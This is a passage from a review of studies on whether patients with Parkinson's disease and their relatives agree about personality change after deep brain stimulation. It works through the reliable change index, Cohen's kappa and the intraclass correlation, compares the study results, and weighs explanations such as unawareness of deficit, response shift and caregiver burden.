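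The Ardouin Scale's measurement properties are also uncertain. *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, a review of such instruments, rates the scale well for the consistency of its items but poorly for agreement between interviewers and stability on retesting. It gives no positive rating for responsiveness, the ability to detect change over time, which a DBS study needs most. Important trials still rely on the scale. According to NEJM Clinician, researchers used it in EARLYSTIM, which randomly assigned 251 patients to drugs alone or drugs with stimulation. The trial was open-label, so patients knew which treatment they were getting when they described their behaviour.

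Answers in an interview also depend on who is in the room. Houeto and colleagues measured social adjustment in an interview with the spouse present. A wife can correct her husband's account, but either of them may hold back in front of the other. An interview about impulses and moods may also miss the change in a man who has become less considerate but has no compulsions.

### The traits a patient fears losing

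Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024), in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, object that most earlier studies looked mainly for pathology. They instead asked patients at the Cleveland Clinic, before surgery, to name the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Each patient and a care partner, in separate sessions, then marked on a line (a visual analogue scale, usually scored from 0 to 100) how strongly the patient showed each characteristic. Both repeated the ratings six and twelve months after surgery.

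Patients most often chose characteristics related to positive emotion, such as humour, optimism and friendliness. Others named integrity, faith in God, hard work or athletic ability, several of which would be hard to find in a standard questionnaire. Higher scores on these lines mean more of a valued characteristic, so the lines can record improvement.

Scores for traits that patients list themselves are weaker at detecting new problems. A patient who fears losing his sense of humour will not think to list "not gambling", so he could take up gambling after surgery and keep the same three scores. The group average also combines different traits, because one patient's 70 may be for kindness and another's for intelligence. In preliminary results from the same research group, Kubu and colleagues found that patients approved for DBS expected their most valued traits to move back towards what they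 had been before the illness, and patients who expect an improvement may be readier to see one.

### Before and after, or from memory

In a prospective study, raters describe the patient before surgery and again afterwards, so they don't have to remember what the patient used to be like. The studies by Pham and colleagues and by Merner and colleagues were prospective. In a retrospective study, raters describe the change afterwards from memory. In the study by Scharfenort and colleagues, half of the DBS patients had started treatment at least four years earlier.

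Memory is a poor guide to small changes over time, and later events can distort it. A wife whose marriage has suffered may remember her husband as gentler than he was. If she believes the operation changed him, she may also look for differences and find them. A prospective study records her first rating before the operation, so she can't revise it later.

Prospective ratings begin when the patient is already ill and medicated, so a return to his earlier character will appear as a change. The person rating him may also use a stricter or looser standard the second time, whereas someone who rates "then" and "now" in one sitting applies the same standard to both. A team that did not collect ratings before surgery cannot collect them afterward, so retrospective ratings are often all that is available when a family first complains.

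Barrash suggests checking a relative's memory by comparing the "Before" scores from two occasions when that relative filled in the Iowa form. The scores should be nearly the same, because both sets describe the patient during the same past period. If they differ by much, the relative's account of how the patient used to be is unreliable.

### Reliable change

Nobody answers a questionnaire in exactly the same way twice. If a patient's score rises by ten points, researchers need to know how often a patient who has not changed would show a rise that large. The reliable change index compares the difference with the size of the error:

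reliable change index = (score after − score before) ÷ (SD × √(2(1 − r)))

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary between patients. The test–retest reliability, r, is the correlation between two sets of scores from people who are not thought to have changed between tests. It is 1 if the two sets match perfectly. The typical error in a single score is SD × √(1 − r), and the formula includes a 2 because both scores contain error. If a patient has not changed, the index will fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95 percent of the time, so researchers usually call a change reliable when the index is outside that range.

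Merner and colleagues found an r of 0.83 between six and twelve months after surgery for the average of a patient's three lines. With that r and a scale whose SD is 10, the denominator is 10 × √(2(1 − 0.83)), or about 5.8, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a threshold of about 11.4 points. A rise from 50 to 62 would therefore count as reliable change, but a rise from 50 to 60 would not.

If the scale is less reliable, with an r of 0.6, the denominator is about 8.9 and the threshold about 17.5 points, so the 12-point rise no longer reaches it.

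Many DBS studies use simpler cut-offs. Merner and colleagues counted a difference of one SD on any single characteristic as meaningful. In the example, that is 10 points, a little below the threshold. With an r of 0.83, about 9 percent of unchanged patients would cross this cut-off by chance, in either direction. A single line is probably less reliable than the average of three, and if its r were 0.6, about a quarter of unchanged patients would cross. Chance errors should produce about as many losses as gains, so they would not explain a large surplus of either. The ten-point cut-off that Houeto and colleagues used does not account for how much the same relative's ratings would vary if repeated.

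The index has limits. If researchers apply the 95 percent threshold to each of 30 characteristics, a patient who hasn't changed will pass it on one or two of them on average. If patients really did change between the two tests used to estimate r, r will be too low and the threshold too high. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are independent. They probably aren't when a relative gives both "Before" and "Now" ratings at one sitting, since the same resentment or hope can affect both. A reliable change may still be temporary or too small to matter in daily life. A patient who is depressed at the second visit can pass the threshold without any change in his traits.

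### Comparing two raters

When patients and relatives use the same scale, researchers can compare their average scores to see, for example, whether relatives give higher ratings for irritability. Researchers have to test the difference between the groups directly, because even if relatives' ratings rise significantly after surgery and patients' ratings do not, the two changes may be too similar to tell apart, especially in a small study.

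Patients and their partners can give the same average rating and still disagree about which patients have changed. Suppose that 40 patients and their wives each answer whether the patient has changed. Ten patients and ten wives say yes, so there is no group difference, but those ten wives may be married to patients who said no. Agreement about individual patients is called case-level agreement. Merner and colleagues report a marked loss in four patients by the patients' own ratings and in four by the care partners' ratings, but the equal totals do not show whether these were the same four patients.

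The usual measure of case-level agreement for yes-or-no answers is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of couples who agree, and pₑ is the proportion who would agree by chance, given how often each side says yes. Suppose that in four of the 40 couples both say yes, in 24 both say no, and in the other 12 they disagree. They agree in 28 couples, mostly because neither side reported a change, so pₒ is 0.70. Each side says yes a quarter of the time, so by chance both would say yes in 6.25 percent of couples and both would say no in 56.25 percent, which makes pₑ 0.625. Kappa is then 0.075 ÷ 0.375, or 0.20, which is not far above chance.

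Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance, and negative when it is worse. It also depends on how common "yes" answers are, so it can be low when change is rare, even if couples seldom disagree. A study should therefore report kappa along with the number of couples who gave each of the four combinations of answers.

For scores on a scale, researchers measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between patients rather than from raters or error. If every wife rated her husband exactly five points more irritable than he rated himself, an ordinary correlation would be perfect, because the differences between husbands would be the same in both sets of ratings. An intraclass correlation that measures absolute agreement would be lower, because each wife's score would differ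 from her husband's.

A patient and his wife can agree fairly well about how irritable he is at each visit and still disagree about whether he has changed. Each person's change score is the difference between their ratings at two visits, so it includes the errors in both ratings. If the real change is small, those errors may account for most of the couple's disagreement.

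## How often patients, relatives and clinicians disagree

The studies that ask both the patient and a relative about personality after DBS are small, mostly with 17 to 49 pairs, and their results seem to conflict. In four groups of patients, relatives reported more deterioration than the patients did. In two others, patients and relatives gave similar accounts. The studies asked different questions, and some compared group averages while others compared the answers within each pair, which partly explains the conflict.

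### A yes-or-no question

Lewis and colleagues interviewed 27 patients and 23 caregivers about whether the patient's personality had changed with subthalamic stimulation. Ten caregivers (43 percent) said that it had, about twice the rate among patients (six, or 22 percent).

The totals do not show how little the two groups overlapped. Both people said yes in only three pairs, and another three patients said yes when their caregivers did not. If Lewis and colleagues interviewed the caregivers of all six patients who said yes, the answers of the 23 pairs were as follows:

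| | Caregiver: changed | Caregiver: not changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient: changed | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Patient: not changed | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Total | 10 | 13 | 23 |

The two people agreed in 13 of the 23 pairs, or 57 percent. But they would often have agreed by chance. Given how often each side said yes, both would have said yes in about 11 percent of pairs (6/23 × 10/23) and both would have said no in about 42 percent (17/23 × 13/23), which makes 53 percent in all. Cohen's kappa is therefore:

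κ = (0.565 − 0.531) ÷ (1 − 0.531) ≈ 0.07

Agreement was barely above chance. Three of the ten patients whose caregivers reported a change reported one themselves, as did three of the 13 whose caregivers reported none. With only 23 pairs, the estimate is rough. The 95 percent interval for kappa runs from about −0.36 to 0.50, so moderate agreement remains possible.

The table is also weaker evidence than the totals that caregivers notice more. In seven pairs only the caregiver reported a change, and in three only the patient did. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time (exact p = 0.34).

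That result depends on the assumption about who was interviewed. Four patients had no caregiver in the study. If the three patients who alone reported change were among those four, then only the caregiver reported change in all seven remaining disagreements. Chance would rarely produce such a split (p = 0.02), and kappa rises to about 0.33. Agreement is weak under either assumption, but only the second gives good evidence that caregivers report change more often.

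Lewis and colleagues did not define "personality", so in some of the ten pairs the two people may have agreed about the behaviour but disagreed about whether it counted as a change in personality.

### Ratings before and after surgery

When a patient and a relative fill in the same questionnaire before and after the operation, their answers depend less on how each interprets a single word. In the 2015 study of 40 patients in Oslo by Pham and colleagues, only 20 patients and 17 relatives completed the UPPS impulsiveness scale both times. Three months after surgery, the relatives' average score for Lack of Premeditation had risen significantly, from 20.8 to 24.5 (p = 0.027). The patients' own average had also risen, from 22.2 to 23.5, but that increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

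Pham and colleagues concluded that relatives seem more sensitive to the change than patients are, but their figures support this only weakly. When the team compared patients' and relatives' ratings directly, they did not differ significantly on any of the four UPPS scales. Relatives reported a significant change only on the premeditation scale. The team ran eight tests of change, one for each scale and kind of rater. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in three.

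The patients also saw a change in themselves. On the Temperament and Character Inventory, which only they filled in, their average persistence score fell from 2.3 to 1.7 (p = 0.006). People who score low on persistence tend to give up when they are frustrated, and Pham and colleagues regard this as another aspect of impulsiveness. Patients and relatives may have noticed the same tendency and reported it on different forms.

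Pham, Skogseid and colleagues (2021), in *Impulsivity in Parkinson’s disease patients treated with subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation*, followed patients from the same hospital for a year, and 32 patients and 17 relatives completed the UPPS both times. The relatives' score for Lack of Premeditation rose from 21.3 to 23.2, which was no longer significant (p = 0.09), and the patients' score rose from 22.6 to 23.6 (p = 0.38). The patients' persistence had fallen again, by the same amount as at three months. Pham and colleagues wonder whether the earlier impulsiveness was a passing effect of stimulation, or whether families had grown used to it and stopped noticing. With only 17 relatives in each study, though, the average rises at three months and one year could easily differ by a point or two by chance.

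Levy and colleagues found a wider gap in a larger group, the 48 patients in Tel Aviv whose families completed the Frontal Lobe Personality Scale. Before surgery, patients and families gave similar ratings. At the follow-up, the families' total had worsened by an average of 11.7 points and the patients' own total by 3.7. Apathy ratings alone had worsened by 4.9 points among families and 1.3 among patients. A general habit among families of judging patients harshly would not explain the gap, because it would have shown up before surgery too. Either the patients changed after the operation or one side began to rate them differently.

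It is hard to tell how firm this result is, because the article's significance values are inconsistent. In one passage, the worsening reported by families has p-values between 0.052 and 0.068, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and a figure legend describes the changes on this scale as not significant. In another passage, the same changes in the total score and in apathy are significant at p < 0.05. The families' scores for the three parts of the scale add up to about 14.6 points, but the total is given as 11.7, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

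Levy and colleagues also asked patients, caregivers and clinicians to rate how intelligible the patient's speech was, on a six-point scale. After surgery the caregivers' ratings fell by 0.83 points, the patients' by 0.56 and the clinicians' by 0.33. According to the article, caregivers and clinicians noticed a significant decline and patients did not, even though the patients' ratings fell more than the clinicians'. The p-value for the patients' ratings is 0.06 in one place and 0.6 in another, so a misprint may partly explain why the patients appear not to have noticed. All the patients and caregivers said that the declines in speech and mental function were tolerable given the overall improvement.

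### Agreement about the past, disagreement about the present

In *Personality Changes After Subthalamic Nucleus Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* (2022), Brezovar, Pažek and colleagues had 27 Slovenian patients and their caregivers each fill in the Iowa Scales, a form normally completed only by relatives. On average 11 months after surgery, they rated the patient as he or she was now and, from memory, before the operation.

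Patients and caregivers remembered the time before surgery in much the same way. They differed over the present:

| Average score (1 to 7, higher is worse) | Before, caregivers | Before, patients | Now, caregivers | Now, patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive disturbance (planning, persistence, judgement, impulsiveness) | 3.05 | 3.06 | 3.61 | 2.99 |
| Disturbed social behaviour (tactlessness, insensitivity, aggression) | 2.52 | 2.50 | 2.99 | 2.53 |

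Caregivers thought that judgement, stamina and irritability had each got worse in more than 30 percent of the patients. Loss of stamina was the only decline that more than 30 percent of the patients reported in themselves.

When Brezovar and colleagues compared the two sets of changes directly, the differences in the table had p-values of 0.038 and 0.031. Neither is significant after a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01 for five tests, one for each dimension of the scale. On the other three dimensions, which cover irritability, motivation and distress, the two groups did not differ significantly even without the correction. The study therefore gives some support to the findings of Levy and colleagues, but it is inconclusive.

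The team also left out some of the patients whose relatives might have had most to report. Of 42 candidates, seven declined to take part. The team then excluded eight because of complications, including two with severe agitation and one with depression after the operation. Those exclusions make sense for a study of lasting traits in stable patients, but they mean that the results are little guide to disagreement in the most troubled cases, such as the couples whom Mosley and colleagues interviewed.

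To find out which patients might be especially vulnerable, Brezovar and colleagues asked patients and caregivers to rate what the patient's personality had been before DBS, using the Big Five Inventory. Caregivers who remembered a more conscientious person reported less disturbance on four of the five Iowa dimensions (correlations from −0.54 to −0.58). Those who remembered a more neurotic person reported more executive disturbance (0.45). The team concluded that low conscientiousness and high neuroticism put patients at risk.

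The patients' own ratings do not support this. Patients who described themselves as having been conscientious tended to report more disturbance, but none of the correlations, which ranged from 0.20 to 0.47, was significant. The caregivers' pattern may reflect the caregivers as much as the patients. Each caregiver described the patient's earlier personality and present behaviour at the same time, so one who had lost patience with her husband might have rated him poorly on both. A team that wanted to select surgical candidates by personality would need ratings made before the operation, preferably by someone other than the person who judges the result.

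### Studies that find agreement

Merner and colleagues, working in Cleveland, came to a more reassuring conclusion. They enrolled 52 of the 54 eligible patients, and 49 pairs of patients and care partners completed all three assessments. Two thirds of the care partners were spouses, and the care partners had known the patients for 34 years on average.

Patients and care partners both gave higher average ratings after surgery to the characteristics that the patients most feared losing. The article reports p < 0.001 for each group, but the care partners' result looks weaker. Their test statistic was 6.7, compared with 16.1 for the patients. If the test covered all three visits, 6.7 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03.

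The team also checked whether the two people in a pair reported similar changes, which few other DBS studies have done. It fitted a line to each person's ratings over the year and correlated the patients' slopes with the care partners'. The correlations were between 0.30 and 0.66 for the valued characteristics, and between 0.44 and 0.48 for a general rating of how far the patient was still the person he or she had been before the first symptoms. So when a patient reported a larger gain than other patients, the care partner tended to report a larger one too, though with many exceptions. The changes in the ratings had no significant correlation with the improvement in motor scores, which is some evidence against the possibility that both people were simply impressed by how much better the patient moved.

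With the team's cut-off of one standard deviation, the counts of individual changes look almost identical. The patients' ratings showed 38 gains and five losses, and the care partners' ratings showed 37 gains and five losses. In both sets of ratings, the five losses occurred in four patients.

Patients and care partners did not report all the same losses, however. Each side reported two losses in cognitive abilities and one in self-regulation, which includes independence and hard work. The patients' other two were a physical characteristic and a virtue. The care partners' other two were a prosocial characteristic, such as kindness or generosity, and one related to positive emotion, such as humour. So at most three of the five losses were the same, and the two sides may not have agreed on any. Depending on how far the two groups of four patients overlap, between four and eight of the 49 patients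 (8 to 16 percent) had lost something they valued, according to at least one rater. That is still a minority, but the higher figure is twice either rater's total.

Clinicians seldom take part in such comparisons, but *Triple perspective* included them. Six months after surgery, 25 patients in Milan marked their psychological and physical improvement on two lines, each running from 0 (no improvement) to 10 (major improvement). Twenty-one caregivers did the same, and three neurologists between them rated 20 of the patients. Neither the caregivers nor the neurologists saw the patients' answers.

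Patients rated their psychological improvement at 6.4 on average, caregivers rated it at 6.1 and neurologists at 5.9, and the differences were not significant. Agreement about individual patients was fairly good. In the 20 cases with all three ratings, the intraclass correlation was 0.74 for psychological improvement and 0.69 for physical improvement. But the 95 percent interval for psychological improvement runs from 0.41, which the article's guidelines class as poor, to 0.90, which is close to excellent.

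The three raters were also judging psychological improvement, which can come from a depression lifting without any change in the patient's traits. The line began at "no improvement", so a wife who thought her husband had got worse had no way to record it. If he thought nothing had changed, both would have marked 0 and been counted as agreeing.

Even here, the caregivers' and neurologists' psychological ratings correlated more strongly with each other (0.71) than either did with the patients' ratings. The neurologists may have based their ratings partly on what the caregivers told them, in which case the two sets of ratings are not independent. Some patients came to their appointments alone and so had no caregiver rating.

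### Agreement on four traits and not on the fifth

In the Swedish and Danish study by Scharfenort and colleagues, most patients reported unwelcome changes in themselves. The study included 32 pairs of patients and relatives, and in 17 of these pairs the patient had DBS. Looking back over a median of four years, 12 of these 17 patients said they had become less extraverted, 11 more neurotic and 11 less conscientious. Their relatives mostly agreed, with 13 reporting lower extraversion and 14 higher neuroticism.

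These patients were evidently able to see faults in themselves, but they were not typical of people who have had DBS. Seven of the 17 said that their motor symptoms had got worse since treatment began, so the disease had probably progressed in many of them over several years despite the treatment. They were also a selected group, because the team could use the answers of only 24 of the 67 patients it first approached, across three kinds of treatment. It added eight more pairs from a later study.

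The similar totals do not show that patients and relatives agreed about individuals. Among the 17 pairs, 12 patients and 13 relatives reported lower extraversion. At least eight pairs must therefore have agreed that it had fallen, but about nine would be expected to agree by chance. The team's low threshold for counting a trait as changed probably also raised the number of reports from both groups.

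Agreeableness was the exception, with a significant difference between patients and relatives (p = 0.008). Eight of the 17 patients thought they had become more agreeable, which in this questionnaire means more helpful, trusting and considerate. Four relatives according to the abstract, but seven according to the results section, thought the patient had become less agreeable. The difference would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the five traits, but not after one that also counted the same five tests on the patients who had an infusion pump instead of DBS.

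People plausibly disagree more about agreeableness than about extraversion. A patient and his wife can both observe whether he still goes out to see his friends. Whether he has become more considerate depends partly on how it feels to live with him, and he may give himself credit for good intentions while his wife judges him by what he does.

### Disagreement without a stimulator

People also disagree about each other's behaviour without DBS, so some of the gap in these studies may be unrelated to the operation. In *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease*, Staubo, Størset and colleagues (2026) compared questionnaire answers from 42 patients taking dopamine agonists with answers from their caregivers. The questionnaire covered gambling, sexual behaviour, shopping, eating and related compulsions. The average total was 8.7 for patients and 8.4 for caregivers.

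The averages matched because the disagreements cancelled out. Twenty patients scored themselves higher than their caregivers did, 17 scored themselves lower, and only five pairs gave the same score. The team calculated that about 95 percent of the differences should lie between 19 points in one direction and nearly 20 in the other. That is more than twice the average score.

The questionnaire also has cut-offs for a probable disorder. Five patients scored above at least one of them by their own account, three by their caregiver's, and only two by both. Overall agreement was 90 percent, mostly because neither person reported a disorder in 36 of the 42 pairs. Kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, works out at only 0.45. Three patients reported hypersexuality above the cut-off but none of their caregivers did, and a caregiver cannot report urges that the patient has kept private.

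On a second questionnaire about the same kinds of behaviour, Staubo and colleagues found that patients reported significantly more problems than caregivers. Baumann-Vogel and colleagues had earlier given that questionnaire to 64 Swiss patient-caregiver pairs and found the reverse, with caregivers reporting more hypersexuality, more punding (aimless, repetitive activity such as sorting objects) and more misuse of dopamine drugs. The Swiss patients had been ill for longer, 11.8 years on average compared with 7.6 in Staubo's study, and reported more severe problems. Staubo and colleagues also suggest that patients have become more aware of these side effects in recent years.

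Studies of other brain conditions give a rough idea of how much agreement to expect. *Frequency, Clinical Correlates, and Ratings of Behavioral Changes* covers 37 people with primary brain tumours. Clinicians and patients agreed moderately on whether the patient's behaviour had changed (kappa 0.45), and clinicians and relatives agreed more closely (0.63). In four cases the clinician identified a change that the patient had not reported, and in six the patient reported a change that the clinician had not.

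Patients and caregivers sometimes agree only modestly about the patient's ordinary traits, even when nobody asks them about change. In *Relationship Between Patient and Informant Assessment of Personality and Cognitive Status* (2020), Tolea and Galvin compared 79 patients at a memory clinic with their caregivers. The intraclass correlations for openness, agreeableness and extraversion were about 0.40 to 0.49, and the caregivers rated the patients as less open and less agreeable than the patients rated themselves. About half of these patients had dementia, so agreement should be better among candidates for DBS. Still, if a team first asks the patient and caregiver after surgery, it cannot tell how much of their disagreement existed before.

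### Why the results differ from study to study

| Study | Pairs | Subject of the ratings | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | 23 | Personality change, yes or no | After surgery | More caregivers than patients say yes; kappa about 0.07 |
| Pham and colleagues (2015) | 17 relatives, 20 patients | Impulsiveness | Before and 3 months after | Only relatives report a significant rise; no significant gap between raters |
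| Pham and colleagues (2021) | 17 relatives, 32 patients | Impulsiveness | Before and 1 year after | No significant change from either side |
| Levy and colleagues | 48 | Apathy, disinhibition, planning | Before and about 16 months after | Worse by 11.7 points (families) and 3.7 (patients) |
| Brezovar and colleagues | 27 | Personality disturbance | About 11 months after, from memory | Only caregivers report worsening; gap not significant after correction |
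| Merner and colleagues | 49 | Three valued characteristics | Before, 6 and 12 months after | Both report gains; changes correlate at 0.30 to 0.66 |
| *Triple perspective* | 20, with neurologists | Psychological improvement | 6 months after | Intraclass correlation 0.74 (0.41 to 0.90) |
| Scharfenort and colleagues | 17 with DBS | Big Five traits | Median 4 years after, from memory | Similar on most traits, opposed on agreeableness |
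| Staubo and colleagues | 42, not a DBS study | Compulsive behaviour | Once, on dopamine agonists | Similar averages, large differences within pairs |

Agreement seems to depend most on what the raters were asked. In the two studies that found agreement, raters judged valued characteristics or improvement. In three of the four groups where relatives saw more deterioration, the questionnaires covered faults such as rashness, apathy and tactlessness. The same husband and wife might agree that he has his sense of humour back but disagree about whether he has become careless with money.

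This explanation has exceptions, since most of the patients Scharfenort and colleagues studied reported faults in themselves. It would be easy to test, because Merner and colleagues also gave their pairs the Iowa Scales, the Frontal Systems Behavior Scale and the NEO. Their 2024 article covers only the ratings of valued characteristics and of the patient's general self. If the same 49 pairs disagreed on the other scales, the choice of question would account for much of the conflict between the studies.

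Differences in timing explain less of the disagreement between studies. Brezovar and colleagues collected their ratings about 11 months after surgery, and Merner and colleagues collected their last ones at 12 months, but they got opposite results. Timing could still matter within a study. A relative asked at three months may be describing a mood that new stimulator settings will soon correct, and one asked after four years is also describing the effects of four more years of Parkinson's disease.

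Levy and colleagues also found the gap in ratings made before and after surgery, so it does not arise only when people rely on memory. Relying on memory may even produce agreement. A couple who have lived with the changes for four years have had time to talk them over and settle on a shared account, which could partly explain why the pairs in the study by Scharfenort and colleagues agreed on so much.

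All these samples leave out people who might have disagreed more. Most of the teams excluded patients with dementia or marked cognitive impairment, who are the least able to judge themselves. Patients also need a relative willing to take part, so a man whose wife left him after the operation is unlikely to appear in these comparisons. Merner and colleagues turned away four of the 58 patients they approached for lack of a care partner. The rate of disagreement among all patients is therefore probably higher than these studies suggest, though nobody knows by how much.

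When the averages after DBS differ, relatives usually give the less favourable account. This holds for the studies in Oslo, Tel Aviv and Ljubljana and for the interviews by Lewis and colleagues. Even in *Triple perspective*, the patients' average for psychological improvement was the highest of the three, though that difference means nothing on its own. The consistent direction across studies is better evidence than any individual p-value, but it is still limited, because teams that find a striking difference between patients and relatives may be more likely to report it, and the two Oslo studies are not independent of each other.

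There is even less evidence about individual patients. Of the DBS studies, only the one by Lewis and colleagues reports enough data to calculate kappa for personality change, and with 23 pairs, the estimate is uncertain by more than 0.4 in either direction. Reducing that uncertainty to 0.2 would require answers from about 107 pairs, more than twice as many as any of these studies had.

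## Why the reports differ and which to believe

When patients and relatives disagree after DBS, the relatives usually give the less favourable account. Patients may be missing changes in themselves, or relatives may be seeing more change than there is. The gap between the average scores looks the same either way, but the possible explanations lead to different predictions about when a gap should appear, which traits it should affect and what should close it.

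### What could mislead the patient

Unawareness of deficit, or anosognosia, is a failure to notice one's own impairment because of a brain condition. It differs from denial, in which a person notices the impairment but won't accept it. If unawareness explains why the reports differ, patients should still describe themselves as they were before the change. Rankin, Baldwin and colleagues looked for this pattern in *Self awareness and personality change in dementia* (2005). They tested 12 people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease of the frontal lobes that often alters personality early, along with 10 people with early Alzheimer's disease and 11 healthy older people.

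Everyone rated their own personality on eight scales of how people deal with others, such as dominance, cold-heartedness and extraversion. A close relative then rated the person twice, as they were now and as they had been before the illness. The scales are standardised so that ten points equal one standard deviation in the general population. The patients with frontotemporal dementia rated themselves 20.7 points less aloof than their relatives said they were now, but within 1.3 points of how aloof their relatives said they used to be. On six of the eight scales, their self-ratings fitted the past better than the present, which didn't happen on any scale among the healthy people. The patients with Alzheimer's disease rated themselves much more accurately overall, but their ratings of submissiveness and extraversion also described their former selves.

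Rankin and colleagues concluded that the patients had stopped updating their self-image. But they treated the relatives' reports as the truth, and the same pattern would appear if a patient hadn't changed and the relative exaggerated. These patients are unlikely to have been unchanged, since specialists had diagnosed them with the help of brain scans and cognitive tests. After DBS, exaggeration by relatives is a real possibility. In the Slovenian study by Brezovar and colleagues, the patients' average rating of their current executive disturbance was close to the caregivers' rating for the period before surgery. Either the patients had not updated their self-image or the caregivers were overstating the change.

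Tests of ability avoid the problem because scoring them doesn't require a relative's opinion. *Trajectories of Self-Awareness Across the Alzheimer’s Disease Spectrum* reports that almost half of the patients with mild Alzheimer's disease overestimated their memory. They did not revise their estimates even after the researchers told them how they had done. Surgical teams screen out people with dementia, so unawareness on this scale should be uncommon among DBS patients.

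A response shift is a change in the standard by which people rate themselves. Suppose a man who snaps at his wife once a week calls himself fairly irritable before surgery. Afterwards he snaps at her daily, but he is busy and among people again and has come to think of this as ordinary, so he gives himself the same score. If response shift explains the gap between patients' and caregivers' reports, the gap should shrink when patients rate "then" and "now" at one sitting, or when they count events instead of choosing an adjective. Brezovar and colleagues collected both ratings at one sitting and still found that only the caregivers reported worsening, although the difference was not significant after correction. Response shift is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. It could contribute more to the gap that Levy and colleagues found in Tel Aviv, where people rated the patient before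 surgery and again long afterwards. Relatives' standards can shift too. A wife who forgave her husband's temper while he was very ill may forgive less of it once he is well.

Patients also answer the questions while being stimulated. If stimulation makes a man overconfident, it alters both his conduct and his judgement of it. He should then also misjudge himself in matters unrelated to his marriage, and his answers should change with the settings. In *Subthalamic stimulation modulates self-estimation of patients with Parkinson's disease*, Florin, Mueller and colleagues (2013) gave patients with and without DBS a calculation task and let them choose how to be paid for it. One option was a tournament, in which pay depended on doing better than others. After accounting for performance, more patients with DBS chose the tournament, including some whose results were in the bottom quarter. Florin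 and colleagues concluded that stimulation had made patients lose "the correct reference frame" for judging their own performance.

Someone who is bad at arithmetic might also enter a tournament because he likes taking risks, and Florin and colleagues think that both overconfidence and a liking for risk played a part. Asking patients to guess their rank would have separated the two. However, in *Modeling impulsivity and risk aversion in the subthalamic nucleus*, brief stimulation on the right side of the brain made 15 patients take fewer risks in a card game. If long-term treatment has the same effect, overconfidence would better explain the tournament choices. But even patients who overrate their arithmetic can still know that they have become short-tempered.

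Finally, the patient may know he has changed and not say so. He chose to have brain surgery, and he may not want to admit that it had a downside, or may fear that the doctor will turn the stimulation down. If so, we would expect him to be more open with people who have no control over his treatment. The closest evidence comes from patients on dopamine agonists. Staubo and colleagues noticed that the patients with the highest scores for compulsive behaviour had caregivers who reported nothing comparable. They speculate that people with the worst problems hide them from their families and possibly their doctors, because they are ashamed or do not want to lose the drug. These patients did admit the behaviour on a research questionnaire, so they may have been choosing whom to tell.

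Some of what patients say does not fit with loyalty to the operation, though. Thomson's patients blamed the stimulation more often than their caregivers did, and most of the patients Scharfenort and colleagues questioned reported faults in themselves.

### What could mislead the relative

Caregiver burden is the harm to their health, mood, finances and social life that caregivers feel has come from looking after someone. A worn-out wife might judge her husband too harshly. In dementia, relatives with a higher burden describe patients as more neurotic and less agreeable, even after researchers adjust for the severity of the illness. But people who have become neurotic and disagreeable are also harder to live with, so this correlation does not show which came first.

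Caregiver burden could explain a gap that opens after surgery only if burden rose after surgery. In *Caregiver burden and caregiver appraisal of psychiatric symptoms are not modulated*, Mosley, Breakspear and colleagues (2018) followed 64 patients in Brisbane and their caregivers, all but one of whom were spouses. They questioned patients and caregivers before surgery and 2, 6, 13 and 26 weeks afterward. The caregivers filled in the Zarit Burden Interview, a standard questionnaire, and rated the patient's impulsiveness and empathy. On average, neither their burden nor their ratings changed. The caregivers fell into a heavily burdened group, with a mean score of about 31, and a lightly burdened group, with a mean of about 11, and few moved between the two. Burden before surgery was the best predictor of a caregiver's burden afterward.

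Caregiver burden may explain why one wife gives worse ratings than another at every visit, but it doesn't explain a new gap like the one in Tel Aviv well, unless the families there had become more burdened. The caregivers in Brisbane also weren't harsher than the patients before surgery. They rated the patients' impulsiveness at 59.2 on average, and the patients rated their own at 60.3.

Mosley and colleagues also found that caregivers' burden was associated with measures the caregivers had not rated themselves. Burden was higher when patients reported more depression and more hypersexuality, and when they made more errors on the Hayling test, which asks people to finish a sentence with a word that does not fit. Disinhibited people tend to blurt out the obvious word instead. At six weeks, caregivers whose partners had developed psychiatric symptoms from the stimulation were significantly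 more burdened than the others (p = 0.0005). When a doctor discounts a wife's report because she is exhausted, the changes she reports may be what exhausted her.

*Patient-Related Factors Influencing Caregiver Burden in Parkinson's Disease Patients*, a Dutch study, compared caregivers of 24 candidates for DBS with caregivers of 23 other patients who had received it a year earlier. After adjustment, burden differed by only 0.57 points, with a 95 percent interval from −2.75 to 3.89. Patients' apathy was significantly related to burden only in the surgery group, although the two groups of patients were about equally apathetic. The researchers suggest that apathy stands out more once movement has improved, or that it disappoints a caregiver who was hoping for a normal life again. If so, a wife could sincerely report that her husband has lost interest in things when only her expectations have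 changed. However, *Caregiver Burden in Parkinson Disease*, a review of research from 2017 to 2022, cites two studies in which burden had worsened after two years.

A depressed relative may see everything in a worse light, including the patient. If so, she should rate him lower even on traits that nobody expects DBS to change, and her ratings should improve when her own mood does. Cavallieri and colleagues summarise a German study in which more than half of the caregivers rated their own well-being as negative a year after the operation. These caregivers were older, more anxious and more depressed than the rest. But their partners' depression had also improved less, so they may have been unhappy because they were living with someone who was still unwell. Mosley and colleagues did not measure the caregivers' mood and recommend that future studies do so.

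If the change is really in the marriage, spouses should report more of it than adult children or colleagues do, mainly in traits that affect them, such as consideration and willingness to give way. In Brisbane, caregivers' average satisfaction with the relationship fell slightly but significantly over the six months, while their average ratings of the patient's impulsiveness and empathy stayed level. Some caregivers may still have become less satisfied and also come to see the patient as more impulsive or less empathetic, since averages can hide such cases.

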